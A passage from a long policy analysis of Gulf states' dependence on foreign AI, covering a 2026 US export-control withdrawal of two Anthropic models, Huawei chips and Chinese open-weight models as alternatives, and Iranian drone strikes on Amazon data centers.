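| Software updates | The software maker or its government | Over months | The installed versions, with unrepaired security flaws |
| Cloud account | The operator or its government | Minutes to hours | Work the customer has copied elsewhere |
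| The model | Its maker or its government | Hours | The chips, and any other model the customer can use |

A ban on exporting new chips takes the longest to cause harm, although chip exports get most of the attention. A ministry can keep using AI immediately after a ban, and the damage comes later, when the data center cannot expand.

Spare parts matter sooner at a large site because some part is always failing. Replacement chips are controlled like new ones, so a government that stops new shipments can usually stop replacements too. If 5 percent of a site's remaining chips failed each year and none could be replaced, about 77 percent would be left after five years. A stock of spares would slow this decline. Without software updates, the machines would keep working but gradually become easier to break into. But some commercial programs check their license over the internet, and an operator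 should find out in advance which of them would stop working if the check failed.

A cloud operator can cut off a customer by refusing their login, even though the customer's files may still be on a disk in Abu Dhabi. It might do this because of a government order or an unpaid bill. Access can also end when a model maker retires an old model or runs out of money. *Sovereign by necessity?* treats the labs' finances as a risk to access (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

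### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* puts the number of these organizations at about 150 in more than 15 countries, and names France, India and Japan among them but no Gulf state.

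At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The department cited national security, after a report that users could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic complied, but wrote the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it did not think this justified recalling the model.

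The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59 p.m. (5:59 a.m. on Saturday in Abu Dhabi), a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

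Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies using the models through a big cloud platform lost them at the same time, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not the platform. Anthropic's other models kept working, and Willison's error message recommended one of them, Claude Opus 4.8.

Two weeks later, on June 26, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organizations, so the exemption helped foreigners only if they worked for one of them or for Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait a little longer. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to restore Mythos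 5 to the foreign organizations that had used it.

When Fable 5 returned, it had a stricter filter that blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. A customer that had built software around the model in June could therefore get somewhat different behavior in July.

### What was new in law

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a type that takes effect at once with no public comment. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The department doesn't publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the breadth of this one unprecedented.

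Mayer Brown's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two novel claims by the Commerce Department. The department treated a model itself as a controlled item, whereas the Diffusion Rule of 2025 had covered only a model's weights, the file of numbers that lets someone run their own copy. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the weights never leave the company's servers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website.

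The department relied on a part of the regulations that concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the license requirement applied to every country, so the department did not have to find anything wrong with a French hospital or an Emirati bank before it stopped their access.

An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Since the controls lasted only 18 days, a court may never decide whether they were lawful. Users could lose access either way, because a company that receives such a letter has to obey it even if it plans to challenge it.

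A government can also limit foreign access without cutting off existing customers. On June 26, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. A Gulf customer outside such a group gets the model later than its American competitors but cannot complain of being cut off, since it never had access.

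### The reaction abroad and in the Gulf

G7 leaders met in France three days after the withdrawal. President Emmanuel Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The European Union said the episode showed that it needed technological sovereignty, and Canada's prime minister pointed to the risk of relying on a few American companies, as Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reported.

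Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* reports that the delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status, under which governments and their cybersecurity agencies would vet organizations before they received advanced models. The delegations reached no agreement at the summit, and Clubic reports that Washington refused a request for a bilateral exemption.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes that the shutdown was a kill switch aimed at allies. The models were also off in the United States, and the analysis describes the restriction on all foreigners as a side effect of export law, the only tool the government had available. This account of the motive is plausible, but it changes little for foreign users, because such a broad measure can cut off a country that nobody meant to punish.

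No Gulf government seems to have made a public statement, and there seems to be no count of the Gulf services that stopped. The Emirati technology site tbreak reported in *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* that developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi had lost both models, and it expected most businesses to manage with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few organizations can have come to depend on it. The mild effect in June is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an older, widely used model were cut off.

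Among business commentators in the Emirates, Ayub (2026) argued in *Anthropic's shock suspension of new AI tools is a wake-up call* that access may matter more than capability in the coming decade. Gulf News' *The real AI risk for UAE firms may be losing access* pointed out that the order applied by nationality rather than location. Foreigners, who do much of the UAE's AI work, could therefore lose access to a model even if Washington exempted Emirati citizens.

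The Gulf funds' shares in Anthropic did not help either. Emirati and Qatari users lost the models along with everybody else.

### Why a data center at home does not secure the model

If Stargate UAE were running and OpenAI received a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, OpenAI would have to stop serving foreign users, including Emirati ministries near the data center. The chips, building and electricity would still be there. The June letter also covered transfers within a foreign country, so it would have applied to a copy of the model already in Abu Dhabi.

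If the Emirati government seized the machines, it would probably find encrypted files whose keys are in America. ADNOC's arrangement with OpenAI and G42 has the same weakness.

The UAE's promotion in July 2026 to the group of close partners for export control would not have prevented this either. Several European countries were already in that group in June and lost access like everyone else. The group's license-free status applies to chips, so a letter to a model maker can cut off access to models without changing that status.

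An analyst should record where a model runs separately from who can stop it. A state controls a model only if it has the weights, the legal right to keep using them, and the staff and chips to run them without the developer's help.

### What a contract can promise

A customer can ask for notice before a withdrawal, help with moving to another model, and a refund. These terms are useful when a supplier changes its prices or products, but they do little against a government order, because the supplier must then break either the contract or the law. A clause requiring the supplier to hand over a copy of a closed model in an emergency would not solve this, since under a June-style order the handover would itself need a license.

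A promise between governments would be stronger. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that states without leading AI companies negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. The Gulf states have already bargained with other governments over chips, so they could reasonably ask for such a promise on models.

The history of satellite navigation gives buyers reason to doubt assurances of continued access to AI models. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Even if a government's assurance is sincere, its successor can ignore it, and no court could force a superpower to restore a buyer's access.

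### Running a model locally

An open-weight model protects a state better against a sudden cut-off if the state stores the weights itself, because nobody can withdraw a file it has already copied. If the state uses an open model through a website or a foreign cloud, the provider can still close the service.

The state also needs enough chips to run the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips linked together. One rack of 72 GB300s would be enough to run one copy of the model, with no backup. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt for Stargate UAE, the rack and its share of the building would cost about $5 million. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic facility for sensitive government work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the Gulf's other AI spending.

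The UAE has an advantage here because its license-free status would let a ministry own such a rack. A Saudi ministry would have to rent one from Humain or another operator, or apply for a license.

Running a model locally also keeps a state's queries inside the country. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a June 2026 analysis, warns that queries to a foreign AI service can reveal which emergencies the state is preparing for.

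The state gives up quality. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step exercise in a simulated company network, work that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap is specific to cybersecurity, and the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Answering questions about a residence permit is much easier, and a model well behind the best can still do it properly.

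### Falcon, Jais and K2 Think

The Gulf states also make their own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research center in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon family. The largest Falcon model of 2023 had 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The institute trained it on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, mostly with text from the public web.

Jais is an Arabic and English model from G42, which trained the first version on computers from the American chip company Cerebras. Arabic text is scarce online, and the training data contained more English than Arabic. Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence worked with G42 and Cerebras to build K2 Think on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Saudi Arabia has Humain's ALLaM, and Qatar has a family of Arabic models called Fanar.

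Little public evidence compares the Gulf models with the leading models of late 2026 on the same tests. Size is a rough guide. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 15 times as many as the biggest Falcon of 2023 and nearly 90 times as many as the first K2 Think, which had 32 billion. Smaller models have improved a great deal since 2023, but if Kimi K3 trails the American leaders, the Gulf models very probably trail them by more. The Gulf models may do better on Arabic dialects or local law, but a ministry would have to test that on its own cases.

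Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, presents Jais and K2 Think as "sovereign options" for countries that cannot build models, in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral). The description is fair with respect to a cut-off, because Alibaba cannot take back the Qwen weights inside K2 Think and Cerebras cannot undo the training of Jais. Foreign suppliers still matter for the next version. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, the university behind K2 Think would have to find another base model or train one itself, and training one would take many more chips than running the finished model.

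### A ministry on the day after

An imaginary Emirati ministry receives 20,000 permit requests a day. An AI system reads each one and drafts an answer, and staff handle the cases it cannot. The ministry rents an American model through a cloud account and loses access at the same hour as in the June cut-off.

When a provider withdraws a model, the effect on a service that uses it depends on how the software was set up. If the software has an older model as a fallback, the service continues with slightly worse answers. If it names only the withdrawn model, requests pile up until somebody changes the setting. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback behavior, because a program can call a model under a name the program's owner has forgotten.

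An order covering every model from the supplier, or from all American companies, would be much worse, though this has not happened. The ministry would then have to choose an open-weight model, find chips to run it, rewrite its instructions and test the results, which could easily take weeks.

A ministry running a local model on its own chips would notice a cut-off only if the dispute lasted long enough for it to run short of spare parts and updates. But it would have a problem that the rented service lacks. In *Tech and AI sovereignty in focus as tension and war grip*, Combs quotes the policy analyst Kevin Allison, who points out that a purely local data center cannot move its work to another region after a fire or an attack. To guard against this, the ministry would need a second site.

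An example with invented but reasonable numbers can help with the choice. In this example, the rented model handles 94 percent of requests without staff, and the local one handles 90 percent. The cut-off lasts 19 days, about as long as in June, and affects every model the supplier offers.

| Arrangement | Cases for staff in a normal year | Cases for staff in a year with a 19-day cut-off |
|---|---|---|
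| Rented model only | 438,000 | 795,000 |
| Local model only | 730,000 | 730,000 |
| Rented model with a local standby | 438,000 | 453,000 |

The local model creates 800 more cases for staff every day, so giving up the rented model makes sense only if the ministry expects to lose it for more than about 16 days a year. The standby is by far the best of the three options on these numbers, though the ministry has to pay for chips that it seldom needs for this purpose. It could use them for internal work the rest of the time. For some services, such as ambulance dispatch, even a few hours without the system may be unacceptable, so the core of the service should run on a local model from the start, regardless of this calculation.

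The standby model has to work if access is cut off, and instructions written for an American model often give poor results on another one. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend testing the switch regularly. If the ministry ran on its local model for one day every three months, its staff would have to handle about 3,200 extra cases a year, but the ministry could find faults before a real cutoff.

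## Weighing Chinese suppliers as an alternative

A local standby model is useful only while the chips that run it still work. A Gulf state that permanently lost American supplies would need another source of chips, cloud services and new models, and China is the only other country that makes all of them on a large scale. Nvidia's American rivals AMD and Qualcomm would not help, because their chips need the same US approvals (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026).

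China is a stronger alternative for AI models than for cloud services or chips. Its best models are free to download, and Gulf organizations already use some of them. Its cloud companies have data centers in the region but struggle to get advanced chips for them. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, cannot meet demand even in China.

### Chinese models in the Gulf

American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Woodward and Rogoyski write that Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI now lead in releasing them. Abu Dhabi's K2 Think is built on one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco's digital subsidiary announced in early 2025 that it was running a model from China's DeepSeek in its Dammam data centers.

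Chinese models are probably used more widely than these examples suggest, because a company that downloads Qwen signs no contract and has no reason to announce it. Anyone assessing a "sovereign" Gulf model should ask which base model its developers started from, since this is rarely clear from the name.

A Chinese model can run on American chips. DeepSeek worked with Huawei's engineers to tune its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei hardware, and did not give Nvidia or AMD the same early access. But the published weights also work with Nvidia's software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). A ministry could therefore run V4 on the GB300s it is already allowed to import. The published terms of the UAE's license-free status cover who receives and uses the chips, not which models run on them.

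The quality gap depends on the task, and the best recent evidence is for hacking. In their July 2026 tests of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes also asked it to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. It scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. It also finished the simulated attack on a company network in only one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The 32 percent is uncertain because the V8 test had only 41 tasks. American companies have also released newer models since July.

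This gap is a strong reason for a defense ministry to keep access to American models if it wants AI to find weaknesses in its own networks, but it hardly matters to a ministry that uses AI to draft letters.

### Chinese clouds in Riyadh and Dubai

In 2023, Huawei opened a cloud region in Saudi Arabia, a group of data centers that serves nearby customers. Alibaba has data centers in Dubai and a Saudi joint venture with the telecom company stc, and in 2025 Tencent announced its own Saudi region. These clouds can host websites, payrolls and databases without any AI chips, so a Gulf company could move much of its ordinary software to them if an American provider left.

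AI work is harder to move because of American rules on who may buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China, but sets a presumption of denial when a company headquartered in China wants them for a site in another country. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for Hangzhou than for Dubai. A joint venture under a Saudi majority owner might avoid the presumption, since it depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

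Huawei has offered a way around the region's chip shortage. In 2025 it pitched foreign customers remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). No hardware has to be shipped, so this is the quickest Chinese substitute a Gulf state could arrange. But the customer's data goes to China, and Huawei or Beijing can end the service as quickly as an American cloud company could end its own.

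### What Huawei makes and what it exports

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so the gap in computing power is wider. Epoch puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

The main limit this year is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. About half of Huawei's chips this year are the 950PR, a variant that uses slower memory. Epoch expects only about 320,000 of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and a quarter of those depend on smuggled HBM.

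Waiting a year or two would not help much. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch also tested a case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, and its output still reached only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips should also stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists Huawei's planned 2029 chip at less than half the 8-bit speed of the Rubin chip that Nvidia is due to ship this year.

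Huawei (2025) said it would meet demand by connecting many chips into very large clusters, built using the manufacturing processes available in mainland China. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), from Shanghai, reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 of the 910C systems, and that such systems can match ones built with advanced Nvidia chips. That can be true of a whole system's speed, but it doesn't account for electricity use, and a pod of thousands of chips also loses time when data has to travel between distant ones. Buyers should also check what is on sale, because Huawei unveiled a pod of 8,192 chips in 2025, but its product page for the Atlas 950 lists configurations of 64 or 1,024.

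Huawei is also behind in software. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is years less mature. Epoch reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier, as V4 shows. Huawei (2026) has published CANN's source code and says that it works with PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used open-source tools for building and running models. A Gulf site that only ran DeepSeek V4 would therefore have less trouble switching to Huawei than one that trained its own models.

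Chinese developers have not fully switched to Chinese chips either. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies still train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly for inference, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Chinese companies were also still seeking American chips in November 2026, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026).

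The known offers to the Gulf are small. In mid-2025 Huawei offered possible customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia its older Ascend 910B chips, in the low thousands. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Emirati side, including the AI university in Abu Dhabi, had shown no interest. Saudi Arabia seemed more open, and one person described talks with the Saudi data and AI authority as advanced. Huawei had closed no deal at that point, and no later report mentions one.

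By September 2026 Huawei itself had lowered expectations. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, told reporters that the company did "not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and had no plan for a full international launch. He said Huawei supplies limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them. A Gulf state could be among them, but no public evidence shows this.

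### Switching a 200 MW site to Huawei

Suppose Abu Dhabi had to fill the first 200 MW of its campus with Huawei hardware and wanted the same computing power. The estimate depends on these assumptions:

- The 200 MW is the power for the computers. Cooling adds 18 percent for either supplier.
- The site would otherwise hold GB300 racks of 72 chips that each draw 140 kW, the maximum in Gigabyte's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. That makes 1,428 racks and about 103,000 chips.
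- The replacement is Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinet, with 64 Ascend 950DT chips and a draw of about 100 kW.
- Both makers' peak speeds are accurate, and Huawei's software uses its chips as well as Nvidia's does.
- Network and storage equipment outside the racks is left out on both sides.

Chips process numbers faster when they use fewer bits for each one, but with less precision. Developers mostly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and run them with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. The main calculation uses 8 bits, as Epoch's H100-equivalents do. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists each GB300 chip at 5 petaflops (PFLOPS), or 5 quadrillion operations a second, which makes 360 PFLOPS for a rack of 72. Nvidia's specification shows 720 PFLOPS because it includes the speedup from a technique that skips zeros. Huawei's cabinet delivers 58.8 PFLOPS without that technique, so comparing it with the 720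 figure would double the apparent gap.

- 1,428 racks × 360 PFLOPS = 514,080 PFLOPS
- 514,080 ÷ 58.8 per cabinet = 8,743 cabinets
- 8,743 cabinets × 64 chips = about 560,000 chips
- 8,743 cabinets × 100 kW = 874 MW, or 1,032 MW with cooling

Matching the computing power of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE with Huawei systems would take almost as much electricity as the project's full gigawatt. The extra demand would be nearly 800 MW, about four fifths of the output of the gas plant under construction at Al Dhafra. The site would also need space for six times as many cabinets.

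The result depends heavily on the kind of work. To answer a question, a model first reads all of it, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again. Memory bandwidth, the speed of this fetching, often limits the writing stage, and Huawei's chips compare much better there.

| What has to match | Huawei cabinets | Ascend 950DT chips | Power for the computers | Power with cooling |
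|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 3,213 | 206,000 | 321 MW | 379 MW |
| 16-bit speed | 8,265 | 529,000 | 826 MW | 975 MW |
| 8-bit speed | 8,743 | 560,000 | 874 MW | 1,032 MW |
| 4-bit speed | 13,517 | 865,000 | 1,352 MW | 1,595 MW |

A site that mostly generates long answers might need only about the figure in the first row, while one that trains models would need something near the middle rows. The assumption about software favors Huawei. If its software got three quarters as much useful work out of the chips as Nvidia's, every Huawei figure in the table would rise by a third.

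Abu Dhabi might instead keep the site at 200 MW and accept less computing. The site would then have 2,000 cabinets with 128,000 chips in total, and 23 percent of the 8-bit speed that Nvidia's racks would provide.

Supply is the bigger obstacle. Matching the 8-bit speed takes 560,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, and Epoch expects the company to make about 320,000 in 2026. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. The wait looks shorter if every type of Ascend chip is counted, because the site needs about 260,000 H100-equivalents, or 30 percent of Huawei's total output this year. Delivery would take three years if Huawei sent a tenth of its output to the site, and six if it sent a twentieth. Nvidia takes about four days to make the computing power the site needs.

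Huawei's chips would also cost more in total. Epoch assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's equivalent chip, the B300. At those prices, the Huawei chips would cost $11.2 billion and the Nvidia chips $4.1 billion. Huawei has since raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, and if Epoch's figure doesn't already include that increase, the Huawei total would be about $18 billion. The two chips cost about the same per unit of memory bandwidth at Epoch's prices, so Huawei's cost disadvantage is smaller for work that depends on memory.

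OpenAI and Oracle would be very unlikely to stay at a site full of Huawei chips, so Abu Dhabi would also have to find other customers while it waited for the computers.

Much smaller orders make more sense. If Moonshot's minimum of 64 linked chips for Kimi K3 also applies to Huawei's hardware, 3,000 chips could run more than 40 copies of the model. So a few thousand chips, the quantity Huawei was offering in 2025, could keep a government's essential AI services running through a long dispute with Washington, though they could not replace a campus.

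### American penalties and Gulf promises

A Gulf buyer of Huawei chips would also risk American penalties. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break US export rules, because Huawei makes them with American technology. It dropped that phrase after Beijing protested, but still warned that unapproved use of the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could bring penalties. The guidance doesn't list the Ascend 950, but the reasoning about American technology probably covers it too.

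Losing American chips would hurt a Gulf state more than any fine. A Huawei order this winter would strengthen the case of officials who want to let G42's license-free status lapse in April 2027. Humain could lose its license too.

G42's promises went beyond Huawei. NDTV Profit reports that G42 told US lawmakers around 2024 that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board in the same period, which gives an American company some insight into whether G42 keeps its promises. A Saudi state-backed fund for AI has said it would divest from China if the US government asked.

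These promises are narrower than they appear in headlines. Humain's pledge to avoid Huawei equipment covers its own purchases but not those of the Saudi data authority or of Aramco, which owns a minority stake in Humain. As reported, none of the promises covers open-weight models. After promising to give up Chinese hardware, G42 helped build K2 Think on a Chinese model, and the US government still licensed chips for G42.

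Several Chinese ties remain in the Gulf:

- An executive of Aramco's digital subsidiary was a keynote speaker at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai in September 2025.
- Prosperity7, Aramco's venture capital fund, joined a 2024 funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu, which Washington put on a trade blacklist in January 2025.
- Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, reportedly took over the fund that held G42's Chinese technology stakes. If so, G42 kept its promise while the stakes stayed in Abu Dhabi.

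Some American officials thought G42's history with Huawei should have been given more weight. Before the July 2026 rule, Commerce Department staff warned that G42 had depended on Huawei's infrastructure and had links to executives who had worked at Chinese technology companies, according to a POLITICO report. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan, which is hostile to the UAE, relayed the report in *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE's Role in Terrorist War on Iran*. The department went ahead with the rule anyway.

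An investment tie is much weaker evidence of dependence than a supply contract. A stake in Zhipu gives Aramco a possible profit and some contacts in Beijing, but no chips. Talks between Huawei and the Saudi data authority matter more, because they could lead to chip deliveries.

### What Beijing can withhold

China restricts technology exports too. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export license, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. An export control law followed that December. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with Washington, Beijing began requiring licenses for several rare earth metals, and factories abroad soon ran short of magnets. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that both the American and Chinese governments have shown the legal power and political will to decide which countries may use advanced AI.

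*If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, an early 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says China doesn't tightly regulate its chip exports. That may be correct, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would act later. Huawei sells nearly all its chips to Chinese customers, so the government has little to gain from a ban. The test would be whether Beijing still allowed exports if Huawei had chips to spare and a Gulf state took a position Beijing disliked, for example over Taiwan.

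Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing new models, and the companies themselves might stop if they decided that giving models away no longer helped their business. A Gulf state that builds on Qwen should therefore keep copies of every version it might want, along with the license terms for each, and plan for the possibility that today's version is the last one released.

Woodward and Rogoyski say the open-weight option is more capable, but also more politically exposed, than people usually assume. Washington could add to that exposure by requiring buyers of American chips to go without Chinese models.

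### A second source or a bargaining card

CSIS calls China a "viable alternative" for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and says both continue to hedge between the United States and China even after G42's break with Huawei. On this view, a Gulf ruler who can turn to Beijing gets better terms from Washington. The Middle East Political and Economic Institute (MEPEI) describes analysts who see the Gulf as a "swing player" that both powers have to court. According to The National, Nazak Nikakhtar, an American trade lawyer, told an event in October 2026 that China might have an edge because its leaders decide quickly.

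There is some evidence that the threat of turning to Chinese suppliers has worked. When Huawei made its offers in 2025, Trump administration officials who favored the Gulf chip deals cited the offers as a reason to approve American sales quickly, before Huawei locked in customers. Other officials answered that Huawei was offering only a few thousand older chips, so the United States could take its time. The United States approved the sales that November, but they also served other American interests, so Huawei's offers may have had little influence.

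Skeptics think the Gulf can threaten to turn to Chinese suppliers but can't follow through. They can point to the shortage of Ascend chips, to Beijing's own controls and to the war. Soliman said at the same event that China's widely reported help to Iran would count in favor of American suppliers. It would be odd for the UAE, which fought Iran, to entrust its ministries' computers to a country that had supplied its enemy. The extent of the help is unclear, however, and MEPEI mentions that a fabricated video of Chinese military trucks resupplying Iran circulated widely during the war.

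The optimists are mostly right about Chinese models, and the skeptics are mostly right about Chinese chips. If OpenAI raised its prices or Washington threatened another cut-off, a Gulf government could credibly threaten to switch to DeepSeek or Kimi, which it could run within weeks on the chips it already has. But anyone who had read Xu's statement would doubt a threat to fill the Abu Dhabi campus with Ascend chips. That threat might have worked better in 2025, when fewer people outside China knew how short the supply was.

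This could change with Huawei's next chip. The Ascend 960 is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, with twice the performance of the 950, but it would still need the same scarce memory. A confirmed delivery of tens of thousands of Ascend chips to any buyer outside China is therefore the sign to look for, because Huawei would be unlikely to export that many unless it had begun to catch up with demand at home.

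## Judging whether the sites can survive a war

War can take away a Gulf state's computing power even when every supplier wants to keep serving it. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American forces, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain struck back. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June to end the war, but the truce collapsed on July 8. By late November American forces were regularly bombing Iran's southern coast and blockading its ports, according to AWP's *Iran will US-Seeblockade durchbrechen*. On December 1 President Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

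### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers, so that a customer using two zones can keep running if one fails. The UAE region has three zones, and the strikes knocked out two at once, according to Tom's Hardware. The sites suffered structural damage, lost power, and had water damage from the systems that put out the fires.

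Banks and payment services had outages. EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat and the trading app Sarwa did too. EnterpriseAM's website also went down, and its staff rebuilt it in another Amazon region, partly from files on their own computers. For the first 24 hours Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire".

Bahrain fared worse, as a second zone failed there in April and took the whole region offline. On September 15 Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved. In Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services were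 designed to withstand. Engineers had planned those zones for fires and power cuts, which rarely hit two buildings in the same month.

Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on the Askar site on July 18 and 21 and on the Zallaq site on July 24, according to ICT Business. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already offline, so the strikes probably destroyed equipment without interrupting many services.

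### What Iran said and what is established

In mid-March, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a list of "enemy technology infrastructure" (Euronews, 2026). All Israel News' *Iran names Google, Amazon, Microsoft as targets in widening regional conflict* counts 29 places on the list, spread across the UAE, Bahrain, Qatar and Israel and belonging to seven American companies. Some of these are offices and research centers, not data centers.

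On March 31 the Guards threatened 18 American companies, according to Simanjuntak of the Asia Society. A later Iranian list included G42, one of only two non-American companies on it, Responsible Statecraft reports. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. No public report describes a strike on Stargate UAE itself.

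The March damage is certain, because Amazon confirmed it. Iran very likely meant to hit the Emirati sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the London defense think tank RUSI, cites the precision of Iran's other strikes as evidence. But the Guards' stated reason for the attack, that the sites support enemy forces, is unproven. They told state media they had attacked partly to find out what role the facilities played, which suggests they didn't know.

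Iran also exaggerated. On July 21 the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) described the claim as unverified. European satellite images later showed damage at both sites but not how much, according to OODA Loop. Official Gulf accounts need checking too. According to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of drone strikes.

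### Why a commercial cloud became a target

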